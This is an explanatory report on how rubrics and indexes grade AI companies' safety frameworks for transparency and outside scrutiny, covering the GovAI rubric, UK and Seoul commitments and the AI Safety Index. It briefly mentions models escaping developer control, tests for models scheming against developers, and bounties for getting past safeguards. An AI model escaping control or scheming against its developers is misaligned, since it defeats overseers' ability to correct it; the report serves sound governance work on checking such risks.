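# Transparency and external scrutiny requirements in rubrics for AI safety frameworks

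## Safety frameworks and the four checks outsiders ask for

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable AI systems. The usual worries are that a system could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a major cyberattack, or escape its developer's control. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

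AI companies write their own safety frameworks and decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Outsiders often have little way to confirm that the companies then put those safeguards in place. Researchers outside the companies have therefore drawn up rubrics, or sets of criteria with a scoring scale, to grade the frameworks. Some of the criteria cover transparency (how much outsiders can learn about what a company has committed to, why, and what its assessments found) and external scrutiny (outsiders' examination of the framework or of the company's decisions and conduct).

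### What a framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides the typical framework into four parts. In risk identification, the company describes how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe and sets thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must apply stronger safeguards. In risk assessment, it states which tests it will run and how it will interpret the results. Risk mitigation covers safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it) and against misuse by customers. Governance covers who makes decisions, who oversees the decision-makers, and how the company may change the document. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives much the same list in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, with thresholds as a separate item.

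Actual frameworks are less complete than this. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. All twelve address accountability, but METR's category includes stated intentions as well as working arrangements, so the full count is weaker evidence of accountability in practice than it seems.

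### One model, from test result to release

In this invented example, a company has trained a model called Heron. Under the company's framework, a model crosses the biology threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon, which is close to the wording METR quotes from Anthropic. To test Heron against this threshold, the company recruits sixty volunteers with undergraduate biology and gives them a harmless stand-in task. Half work with Heron and half with an ordinary search engine. The Heron group gets 46% of the steps right and the search group gets 31%.

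The framework doesn't define "significant" with a number, so the company has to judge whether fifteen points qualifies. The safety team writes a memo arguing that Heron's users still failed at the hardest steps, and a committee of executives agrees that the model has not crossed the threshold. A company's decision that a given model has or has not crossed a threshold is called the threshold determination, and nearly everything afterwards depends on it. If the committee had decided the other way, the company would have had to tighten security, strengthen its filters on biology questions, and reassess the remaining risk. Instead, Heron goes on sale with the ordinary safeguards and a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The card's only sentence on biology is that Heron did not reach the threshold.

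An outsider could have stepped in at several points. Before the trial, someone could have objected that the threshold was too vague for any result to count as crossing it. A tester could have asked whether the volunteers had enough time with the model and whether their version refused dangerous questions. Refusals would make Heron look less capable than it is for anyone who can get around them. A reviewer could have checked the memo against the data. Months later, an auditor could have checked whether even the ordinary safeguards were running.

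Real determinations follow a similar path. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it now believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Companies do sometimes make an inconvenient determination unprompted, but this one was still OpenAI's own decision. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's later account of its process, describes determinations going to an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, but says only that they "may be reviewed" there.

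### The four demands

Outsiders first ask companies to publish both their safety frameworks and the findings of their assessments. Anyone can then examine them, including critics whom the company would never invite in. A reader of Heron's framework would notice the missing number, and a biologist who saw the 46 and the 31 could dispute the conclusion. Publication also lets people track how promises change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Without dated public versions, outsiders could not tell which promise applied to which model. But readers of a published result must still trust that the company ran the test as described.

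Third-party review of threshold determinations examines the reasoning behind the decision. A reviewer with access to the trial data might find that most of the Heron group gave up after twenty minutes with the model, in which case the 46% means very little. The company could have left that out of the system card without stating anything false. The review has to cover the company's conclusion as well as the test results, because a company can hire excellent external testers, receive alarming results, and still draw a reassuring conclusion from them. It also has to happen before release if it is to change the decision.

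Through notification, companies can give government officials details that would be dangerous to publish, and can do so before a model goes on sale. Officials who hear from several companies may notice that some are nearing the same threshold within a few months of each other, which the companies themselves would not know. Officials also have legal powers that no reviewer has. These benefits depend on officials reading the notices carefully.

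The last check is an adherence audit, in which outsiders examine whether the company did what its framework says. Only this check would catch a required test that staff skipped to meet a deadline, or a biology filter that engineers switched off and forgot to turn back on. Alaga and colleagues call it an implementation audit and distinguish it from expert review, in which outsiders judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. The distinction matters because a company can fully follow an inadequate framework or fail to follow a good one.

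### Disclosure and verification

Grading published frameworks is useful, but a company can score well on its text and still behave poorly, and vague text makes its conduct hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers' frameworks, gives vagueness as a main reason outsiders cannot tell whether companies have kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54% in that assessment, three times the median.

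A related distinction is between disclosure and verification. A company disclosing information chooses what to share, while verification requires someone else to test the company's claims against evidence it did not select. A system card is disclosure, however long it is. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that firms might share, for example, a report confirming that a safeguard has brought a model up to the predefined standard. If the firm writes that report itself, outsiders learn the conclusion but have to take the evidence on trust.

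*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument for going further. It argues that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and because other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". It adds that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. It proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public material and defines four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on the company's word. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. By the paper's own account, the top two are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

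Some of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. The confidentiality point is hard to dispute, because if some evidence must stay private, either a trusted outsider sees it or no outsider does. But the argument does not show that verification can replace disclosure. With verification alone, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues note that access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor also needs a published commitment that is specific enough to check, which a phrase like "significantly help" is not.

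Companies have begun to give outsiders access to more than documents. In late 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to give four outside evaluators access to source code, training data and staff as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### The UK guidance of 2023

All four demands are older than most of the frameworks. They appear, some more firmly than others, in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the government's AI Safety Summit.

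The government suggested that companies make their thresholds public and consider releasing high-level summaries of their risk assessments. It was more definite that companies should inform the relevant authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, once they have put safeguards in place and reassessed the remaining risk. It also wanted verification mechanisms, such as independent audits, to give outsiders more confidence that companies carry out their policies as intended.

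The government only implied that threshold determinations should be reviewed. It explicitly asked for outside testing by independent evaluators, especially before deployment, with enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (to train it further for a purpose), and access to versions without safety measures. It also asked companies to define thresholds so precisely that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them, a standard that means little without a second observer. Heron's threshold would clearly fail it. The government conceded that the science was too young for predefined tests to catch every risk reliably, so some judgment would remain.

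It also saw the tension with security. Its answer was to give different audiences different versions: complete information for government, what they need for independent evaluators, general summaries for the public, with dangerous or commercially sensitive passages removed. It floated an independent panel to oversee what companies withhold, and warned against procedures so strict that they produce excessive opacity. None of this was binding. The government described the document as a potential menu. (California and the European Union have since made some of these practices legal duties.)

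Six companies released safety policies on the same day. In a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the policies with the guidance. They broke the guidance into 42 practices and gave each company 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for failing to. Anthropic scored 82% (a B on the reviewers' letter scale), Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% and OpenAI 74% (all Cs), Amazon 58% (an E) and Meta 48% (an F).

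The companies were weak on outside scrutiny. None followed the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, and none did particularly well at sharing information with government. The reviewers wrote that even Anthropic should share more with external auditors and authorities.

The totals deserve less weight than those findings. All 42 practices counted equally, so a company earned no more for sharing risk assessments with government than for doing safety research. All six companies met the safety research practice, which the reviewers suspected was too loosely worded. Anthropic lost points on data audits because it seems to have read a question about training data as one about user data. That deduction is fair if the aim is to grade a statement, but readers learn little from it about how Anthropic handled its data.

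### What the companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The promise was voluntary, and at the end of 2025 METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed six signatories without a framework.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups its commitments under three outcomes. The third is that companies' approaches to safety are "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", and two paragraphs set out what this involves. Their wording is quoted from the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

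In paragraph VII the companies undertake to be publicly transparent about how they implement everything else, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It is unclear whether the proportionality test covers both exceptions or only the commercial one. If it covers only the commercial one, any increase in risk, however slight, justifies withholding information. If it covers both, a company must weigh the increase in risk against the public's interest in knowing. Under either reading the company makes the judgment itself, because the commitments do not include the independent panel that the UK had suggested seven months earlier.

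Companies that withhold information from the public "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is the UK's idea of different versions for different audiences, and it means that companies cannot justify withholding information from everyone solely because it is unsuitable for publication. The promise is soft, however, because it does not define "trusted actors". A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so other countries have no particular claim to the information, even if millions of people there use the model. The commitments also do not specify when companies should share. The UK had asked for notice when a model met a threshold, but the Seoul signatories did not promise this.

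In paragraph VIII, companies commit to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks (expert review), and their adherence to those frameworks (the adherence audit). The commitment is only to explain, so a company that wrote "no outsider checks our adherence" would still meet it.

That requirement has some force, because a company that says nothing breaches it, and a grader can ask a definite question about each framework. Alaga and colleagues published their rubric a few months after the Seoul summit and modelled its three categories roughly on the three Seoul outcomes. Under the third category, they ask whether the outside review and audits actually take place.

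## The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric: clear commitments, expert review and audits

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung in September 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks by then, and another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish one by February 2025. Alaga and colleagues wanted governments, academics and civil society to be able to judge the frameworks, and hoped that companies would compete for better grades.

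The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). Credibility and robustness fall under effectiveness, which is about whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment fall under adherence, which is about whether the company can keep its commitments, whether its staff have reason to, and whether the people responsible have the means. Transparency and external scrutiny fall under assurance, which is about outsiders' grounds for confidence in the other two categories. The paper makes these abstract criteria more concrete with 21 indicators, five of them for assurance.

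### The five assurance indicators

The first transparency criterion is clarity, meaning that the commitments are worded precisely enough for readers to agree on what the company has promised. Many real commitments would score poorly on this criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

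The test for comprehensiveness is much more demanding, because a third party must be able to implement the framework from the text alone. For example, the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, tested it on sixty volunteers. Someone repeating that process would need to know how many volunteers to recruit, what training they should have, how long they get with the model, whether their version refuses dangerous questions, what gap between the two groups counts as significant, and who decides. They would need the same detail about security and filters. A promise to run a trial with sixty volunteers before every release is clear, but it omits nearly all of this information.

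The last transparency indicator is rationales, the company's reasons for its choices. If Heron's developer explained why it chose its biology threshold, a biologist could challenge the reasoning instead of only saying that she would have chosen differently. Reasons also help outsiders judge revisions to the document. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments seem to have weakened between versions, and that when a company publishes no change log or justification, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has made a sensible adaptation or retreated from its commitments.

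External scrutiny has two indicators, expert review and implementation audits (called adherence audits so far in this report). Alaga and colleagues want experts to review the framework when the company drafts it and again at each update. An early review is more useful than a late one because a company can change a threshold fairly easily before it has a finished model whose release depends on the result.

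The paper recommends that the audits recur, for example every year, and that companies preferably publish the results. Unpublished results can inform a company's board but not the public. Outsiders can catch some breaches without an auditor. When xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results, anyone could see that the card was missing. They could not see that engineers had left a filter switched off. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the rubric among several works that recommend audits of this kind, and notes that practical guidance on conducting them was still lacking.

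### What the indicators leave out

None of the five indicators covers sharing information with governments, which is a little surprising in a rubric modelled on the Seoul outcomes, since those mention governments explicitly. A company's assurance rating is the same whether it briefs officials before every release or never contacts them.

The rubric also has no indicator for outside review of a single threshold determination, and an adherence audit would not provide that review. Suppose that Heron's developer ran the required trial, wrote the memo and put it before the right committee. An auditor could confirm all of that and still have no reason to ask whether the difference between 46% and 31% was too small to matter. If the framework said that a determination must rest on sound evidence, a bold auditor might reopen the question, but an annual audit could easily come months after Heron went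 on sale.

The rubric also has no rule for information hazards. Some of the detail that a third party would need in order to implement a framework, such as which laboratory tasks best reveal a model's skill with pathogens, could help the wrong reader. A company that withholds those tasks for good reason fails the comprehensiveness test in the same way as a company that never designed any. Graders can make allowances, but each will make different ones. (The clash between replicable tests and secrecy is wider than this rubric and gets its own section below.)

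Finally, the rubric gives graders no test of a reviewer's independence. They need not establish who chose the reviewers, who paid them, or whether they could publish a finding that the company disliked, so five former employees on generous contracts could count as outside experts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges a similar gap in its own scheme, under which a company could score well by committing to third-party audits and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to do them properly.

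### Grading a framework

Suppose Heron's developer has an eight-page framework. It promises biology and cybersecurity tests before the release of every flagship model, and names the committee that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The biology threshold is still "significant" help, with no number. If a model crosses it, the company will tighten security within a reasonable period. Two pages explain why biology and cybersecurity are the greatest dangers, but none explains the choice of thresholds. The framework mentions outsiders only to say that the company will seek external input where appropriate.

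The company has done more than that. Five named specialists reviewed the first draft, and the company published their comments. Last spring an accounting firm checked whether staff were following the framework and put a four-page summary online.

A grader might begin with transparency. Clarity might earn a C, because the promise to test every flagship model is firm, but "significant" and "reasonable period" are vague exactly where a strict reading would cost the company money. An E seems fair for comprehensiveness, because someone with only these eight pages could not run the biology trial or choose the security measures. The rationales might earn another C, because they cover the choice of risks but not the choice of thresholds.

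The grader must combine these judgments into one grade for the whole criterion. With A as 5 points and F as 0, the average of C, E and C is 2.3, which is closest to a D. A stricter grader could give an E, arguing that the whole document depends on the biology threshold and that nobody can rely on the rest while that threshold is undefined.

Graders could disagree more about external scrutiny, because the rubric describes the criterion in two ways. In the summary of the criteria, it is whether the framework "is scrutinized" by outsiders, while the fuller discussion calls for "explicit commitments" to such scrutiny. Two graders who agree about every fact could therefore give different grades. One follows the summary and gives a B, because there is a published expert review and a completed audit, but the experts saw only the first draft and the audit summary is thin. The other follows the fuller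 discussion and gives a D, because he finds only one promise of scrutiny, hedged with "where appropriate".

A start-up that had just promised yearly audits and expert review of every update, but had not yet done either, would get a generous grade from someone who grades promises and a lower one from someone who grades practice. Grading promises is more useful for a new framework, which has no record yet. After two or three years the record should count for more, although a company that arranges scrutiny without promising it can quietly stop. It would help if graders reported promises and practice separately.

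More detailed criteria would reduce these disagreements but not eliminate them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* has 65 criteria with checklists, but still warns that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage satisfies an item.

### Survey, Delphi study or audit

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric: surveys, Delphi studies and audits. The methods differ mainly in what the grader can see.

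In a survey, experts grade a company's framework separately, usually from public documents. A survey is cheap and can include many people, and the company cannot prevent it. The spread of grades is also informative if someone looks at it. Suppose ten experts interpret external scrutiny one way and give the company a B, while ten interpret it another way and give it a D. The average is a C, which no one gave, and a reader who saw only the average would think the experts agreed that the company was middling.

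In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds. They grade, see a summary of one another's grades and reasons (generally without names), and grade again. By the second round, the twenty experts would probably have noticed that they were answering two different questions, and could settle on one. But they would still have the same documents. If the accounting firm's summary left out an embarrassing finding, discussion among experts who had read only the summary would not reveal it. Experts can also converge in later rounds because they defer to the majority.

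An auditor with inside access can read the full report behind the four-page summary, interview the staff who run the filters, and check whether anyone acted on the five specialists' comments. This access matters most for the adherence criteria, where public documents are weakest as evidence. For example, an outsider can learn very little from a company's account of its staff's incentives about whether an engineer would dare to delay a launch. However, audits depend on the company's cooperation, and their results rest on the judgment of a few people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of companies' compliance with their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

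For transparency, inside access can even be a handicap. An auditor who has spent three weeks in the building knows what the safety team means by "significant" and may no longer notice that the text fails to define it. A stranger notices at once. A sensible arrangement would use outsiders to grade transparency and auditors to grade adherence, which the rubric permits because each criterion gets its own letter. ("Audit" has two meanings here. An implementation audit is something a company earns credit for, while an audit as a method is a way of awarding all seven grades. One visit could serve both purposes.)

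### Adding or multiplying the grades

Seven letter grades per company are hard to compare across a dozen companies, so some readers will want a total score. If every criterion counts equally, assurance makes up two sevenths (29%) of the total, and external scrutiny alone makes up 14%. Adherence makes up 43%, only because it has three criteria. In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the category scores instead of adding them.

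To see the difference, suppose the two graders agree about everything at Heron's developer except external scrutiny. The points again run from 5 for an A to 0 for an F. The product uses each category's average divided by the maximum of 5.

| Category | Criterion | Her grade | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | C (3) | C (3) |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | D (2) | D (2) |
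| Adherence | Feasibility | B (4) | B (4) |
| Adherence | Compliance | C (3) | C (3) |
| Adherence | Empowerment | D (2) | D (2) |
| Assurance | Transparency | D (2) | D (2) |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | B (4) | D (2) |
| **Sum** | | 20 of 35 = 57% | 18 of 35 = 51% |
| **Product** | | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

Replacing her B with his D cuts the product by a third but the sum by only six points. Most of that difference is an effect of scale. Taking the cube root of the product puts it on the same scale as an average, and the totals are then 56% and 49%, almost the same as with the sum. The choice of method hardly matters for a framework of fairly even quality.

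The choice between adding and multiplying scores matters a great deal when a company's grades are uneven. Adding gives a company with an A on all five criteria for effectiveness and adherence and an F on both for assurance 25 of 35 points, or 71%, while a company with seven Cs gets 60%. Multiplying gives the first company zero, while the second still gets 60% after the cube root. Under addition, a company can refuse all outside checks and still score higher than an average competitor that allows some.

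The zero results partly from the points assigned to each grade. If an A were worth 6 and an F worth 1, multiplication would give the closed company 55% and the other 67%. The closed company would still rank lower, but the verdict would be much milder. Letter grades rank frameworks without measuring how much better one is than another, so anyone who converts them to points should state the conversion they chose.

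Whether multiplication is right depends on what the total is meant to measure. Effectiveness and adherence seem to multiply. If a framework has an 80% chance of keeping risk acceptable when followed, and the company has a 50% chance of following it, the chance that it works as intended is 40%, and excellence in one can't make up for failure in the other. Assurance is different because a sound framework that the company faithfully follows protects people whether or not outsiders can tell. The lack of an audit should therefore not reduce an estimate of safety to zero, but it should greatly reduce a total meant to express how much confidence outsiders are entitled to have, because they cannot know that the five As are deserved.

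In practice, the closed company would rarely get its five As, because graders working from public documents could not find the evidence for them. These graders would also mark down credibility and compliance. Only an audit with access to internal information could produce grades as far apart as five As and two Fs. In a survey of public documents, poor transparency therefore lowers grades on other criteria too, and assurance affects the total more than its 29% weight suggests.

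### The paper's limitations, and its use since

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure, that graders need expertise in AI safety, and that a framework's quality may depend on things the seven criteria don't cover. Graders may also struggle to distinguish between adjacent grades, and a company can't learn from a low grade alone what to change. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly criticises high-level criteria such as robustness for not specifying which practices would satisfy them.

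The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric uses vague criteria, and there is a decent case for doing so. A precise criterion is easier to score but also easier to satisfy without achieving its purpose. For example, a company could meet a requirement to commission an audit every twelve months with a two-day visit from a firm that knows nothing about AI. A grader asked how well outsiders scrutinise the framework could mark that visit down. The more detailed scheme is explicitly limited to measuring whether commitments are present, not whether the processes behind them are any good. Good practice in this field is also still unsettled, and a checklist written in 2024 could have entrenched practices that nobody yet had reason to defend. But the case for vague criteria holds only if graders use their judgment well and explain their grades, because a D for external scrutiny is of little use to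 a company that doesn't know how the grader interpreted the criterion.

Nobody appears to have published a set of grades under the rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which surveyed the field at the end of 2025, describes it as a proposal that its authors had not applied, and the scored assessments it lists are separate schemes. When Anthropic overhauled its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, researchers Williams and Freund assessed the new version in prose on GovAI's blog. Their post, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, praised the new public reports and roadmap but objected that these still rely largely on self-reporting, with Anthropic judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. Under the rubric, that would mean a good grade for transparency and a worse one for external scrutiny. Williams and Freund also explained why their view had improved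 after a rather negative first reaction, which letter grades could not have conveyed.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to the survey method in regular use. Its reviewers also give letter grades, and the highest in the July 2026 edition was Anthropic's C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But they base their grades on the institute's own indicators, which cover much more than the frameworks.

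## The AI Safety Index: grading what companies disclose about outside testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers companies' actions as well as their promises. Seven experts graded nine companies for this edition, the fourth and latest: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral.

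The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents. The staff also sent every company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

The reviewers include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Robert Trager, who also works for GovAI; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer reads the evidence in the domains they know best, gives every company one letter grade per domain rather than per indicator, and decides how much each indicator counts. SaferAI, a research organisation that also rates frameworks, uses fixed weights instead. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American scale,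 from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and averages the six domain scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C) and Meta with 1.32 (D+). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The numbers are more informative than the letters because the Future of Life Institute rounds down. OpenAI scored 0.03 points lower than in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), which took it from a C+ to a C, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that neither the numbers nor the letters certify how safely a model behaves in use.

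External safety testing is a small part of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the six risk assessment indicators equally, it would make up a sixth of a sixth, or just under 3%. Nobody outside the institute can calculate its actual weight, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

### The indicators on disclosure and outside checks

Three of the six risk assessment indicators involve outsiders. One, independent review of safety evaluations, covers whether a company hired outsiders to verify its dangerous-capability tests and judge how it interpreted the results. This is similar to the review of threshold determinations described earlier. The evidence sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, so the indicator did not distinguish between them.

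For external safety testing before release, reviewers saw who the testers were, which version of the model they used, how long they had it, what ties they had to the company and how free they were to publish. xAI specified no outside testing in its system card for Grok 4.1, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. Bug bounties, which pay people who find and report flaws, differed mainly in scope. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a new way of getting past its biology safeguards on any question, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for something similar. xAI's programme excluded the model's behaviour altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI both made participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so their programmes help the companies find flaws but give the public little information.

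The other three indicators also depend heavily on disclosure, because reviewers mostly judged internal tests by what companies had published about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their threshold determinations, the reasons for them and a fair amount about their methods. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left many details to a longer report on an earlier model, and the reviewers placed the company slightly behind the other two on detail. xAI published test scores but not the risk level it had assigned. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral reported no dangerous-capability tests of their flagship models. No company had run a controlled trial like the one in the Heron example on its flagship model, although Anthropic had run one on its previous model.

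The institute gave reviewers a description of each letter grade. For risk assessment, an A requires strong independent review, a B allows "limited external review", a C means "little external input" and a D means none. But the descriptions also cover the quality of the tests and how well the company controls serious harms. A company with excellent internal tests and no outside testers would match the B on quality and the D on outside review, and each reviewer would have to decide which grade to give.

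This makes the results hard to interpret. Meta named eight outside organisations that had worked on its Muse Spark model and got a D+ for risk assessment, while Google DeepMind named three and got a C+. The published comments mention that Meta ran no manipulation tests, but they don't explain how much its outside testing helped its grade. Anyone who wants to compare companies on outside testing alone has to check the evidence sheets.

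In the safety frameworks domain, outside review is one part of an indicator called risk governance, which also covers who owns each risk, the company's culture and what it discloses. The staff took the indicators from SaferAI but left the scoring to the panel. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, partly because its framework provides for third-party checks of procedural compliance and outside review of its risk reports. Google DeepMind got a C, and reviewers objected that it had no internal or external audit mechanism. xAI got a D for a framework with no audit or oversight body. Companies without a framework got a little credit for signing an international commitment, though one reviewer thought they hardly deserved it.

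The index covers sharing with governments under information sharing, where one indicator assesses companies' commitments and record on reporting serious incidents. The survey also asked companies whether a written policy requires them to notify authorities when a model exceeds the risk level at which their own framework forbids deployment. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind quoted its framework, under which it "aim[s] to share" information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This is weaker than a duty to notify, and Google DeepMind decides when the condition applies. The panel recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

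### Seven questions about outside testing

The survey's section on testing before release has seven questions, although its heading gives the number as six. Z.ai answered no to the first, which asked whether it had commissioned any such tests, and so skipped the rest. The other four companies answered as follows.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular | UK AI Security Institute |
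| What ties did they have to the company? | Three of six listed as free of financial ties | Paid, after checks on their independence | No answer | No answer |
| What was the deepest access? | A version not trained to refuse | Safety filters switched off | A version not trained to refuse | No answer |
| What was the longest continuous access? | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer | No answer |
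| Who publishes the findings? | Varies: testers, OpenAI or nobody | The company, in its own summary | No answer | Testers after company review, and the company in summary |
| How heavily could they use the model? | More than customers, with a cap | More than customers, with a cap | More than customers, with a cap | No answer |
| Does the company keep a record of their work? | Not if they ask and it is feasible | No | No answer | No answer |

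Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, answered only two of the seven questions. It referred the institute to its system cards, and the staff used them to fill in some of the gaps. For example, the UK institute had tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of misalignment and could read all of the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. But the cards did not give the length of the tests or the UK institute's financial ties, if any.

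OpenAI's answers show why the institute added the question on ties in this edition. The question before it asks about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI named several, then listed only METR and the two government institutes as free of financial ties. That leaves out Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, some of whom decline, and says payment never depends on the result. That removes the crudest incentive, but a tester who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to publish something damaging. (The conditions for independent scrutiny get their own section below.)

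No company ticked the options for letting testers fine-tune the model, which the UK government had asked for in 2023, or giving them access to its internal workings. None had promised in advance to reprint a tester's report without redactions. OpenAI ticked the option that lets testers publish without its approval, but explained that this applies only to tests they run independently on the released model. Testers still need approval to publish findings from before release, which are the ones that could embarrass a company about its decision to release. METR, however, published work from such a period and said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

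### Publishing the whistleblowing policy

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. It belongs among the transparency criteria because employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken its framework. Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer learns that colleagues switched off a biology filter to speed up the service. If the policy is public, she can read it or show it to a lawyer without telling her employer, and outsiders can check whether it protects staff who go to a regulator.

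In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full policy. A year later Anthropic had too, but the other seven of the nine companies had not. Anthropic's public policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while a broader internal policy covers violations of the law and of other company rules. Meta keeps its policy private and publishes a summary in its code of conduct. Asked in the survey for the reason, Meta described the policy but did not give one. Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered that nothing had changed since the previous year.

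The reviewers used separate indicators for whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating a report and checking that the system works. In the survey, OpenAI did not tick the box for misleading statements about a model's abilities to regulators, the public or evaluators. This is a serious omission for outside scrutiny, because an outside tester who has been misled may depend on an insider to correct the information.

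Publishing a policy was not enough for a good grade. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and cited an allegation about its dismissal of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. They made the same complaint about Meta, which got a D+ and was enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. It is sensible to grade the record as well as the policy. A published policy is easy to verify and gives staff something to hold the company to, but an employee deciding whether to speak will probably pay more attention to how the company treated the last person who did.

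### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The two highest-ranked companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both got a C+ for risk assessment, but the institute names OpenAI as the leader because of its broader tests and its range of outside testers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to government institutes and to specialists in biology, cybersecurity and deception, and two more groups tried to break the model's safeguards. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Another credited Anthropic with strong internal tests of whether its model could do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers, which is presumably why the two companies got the same grade.

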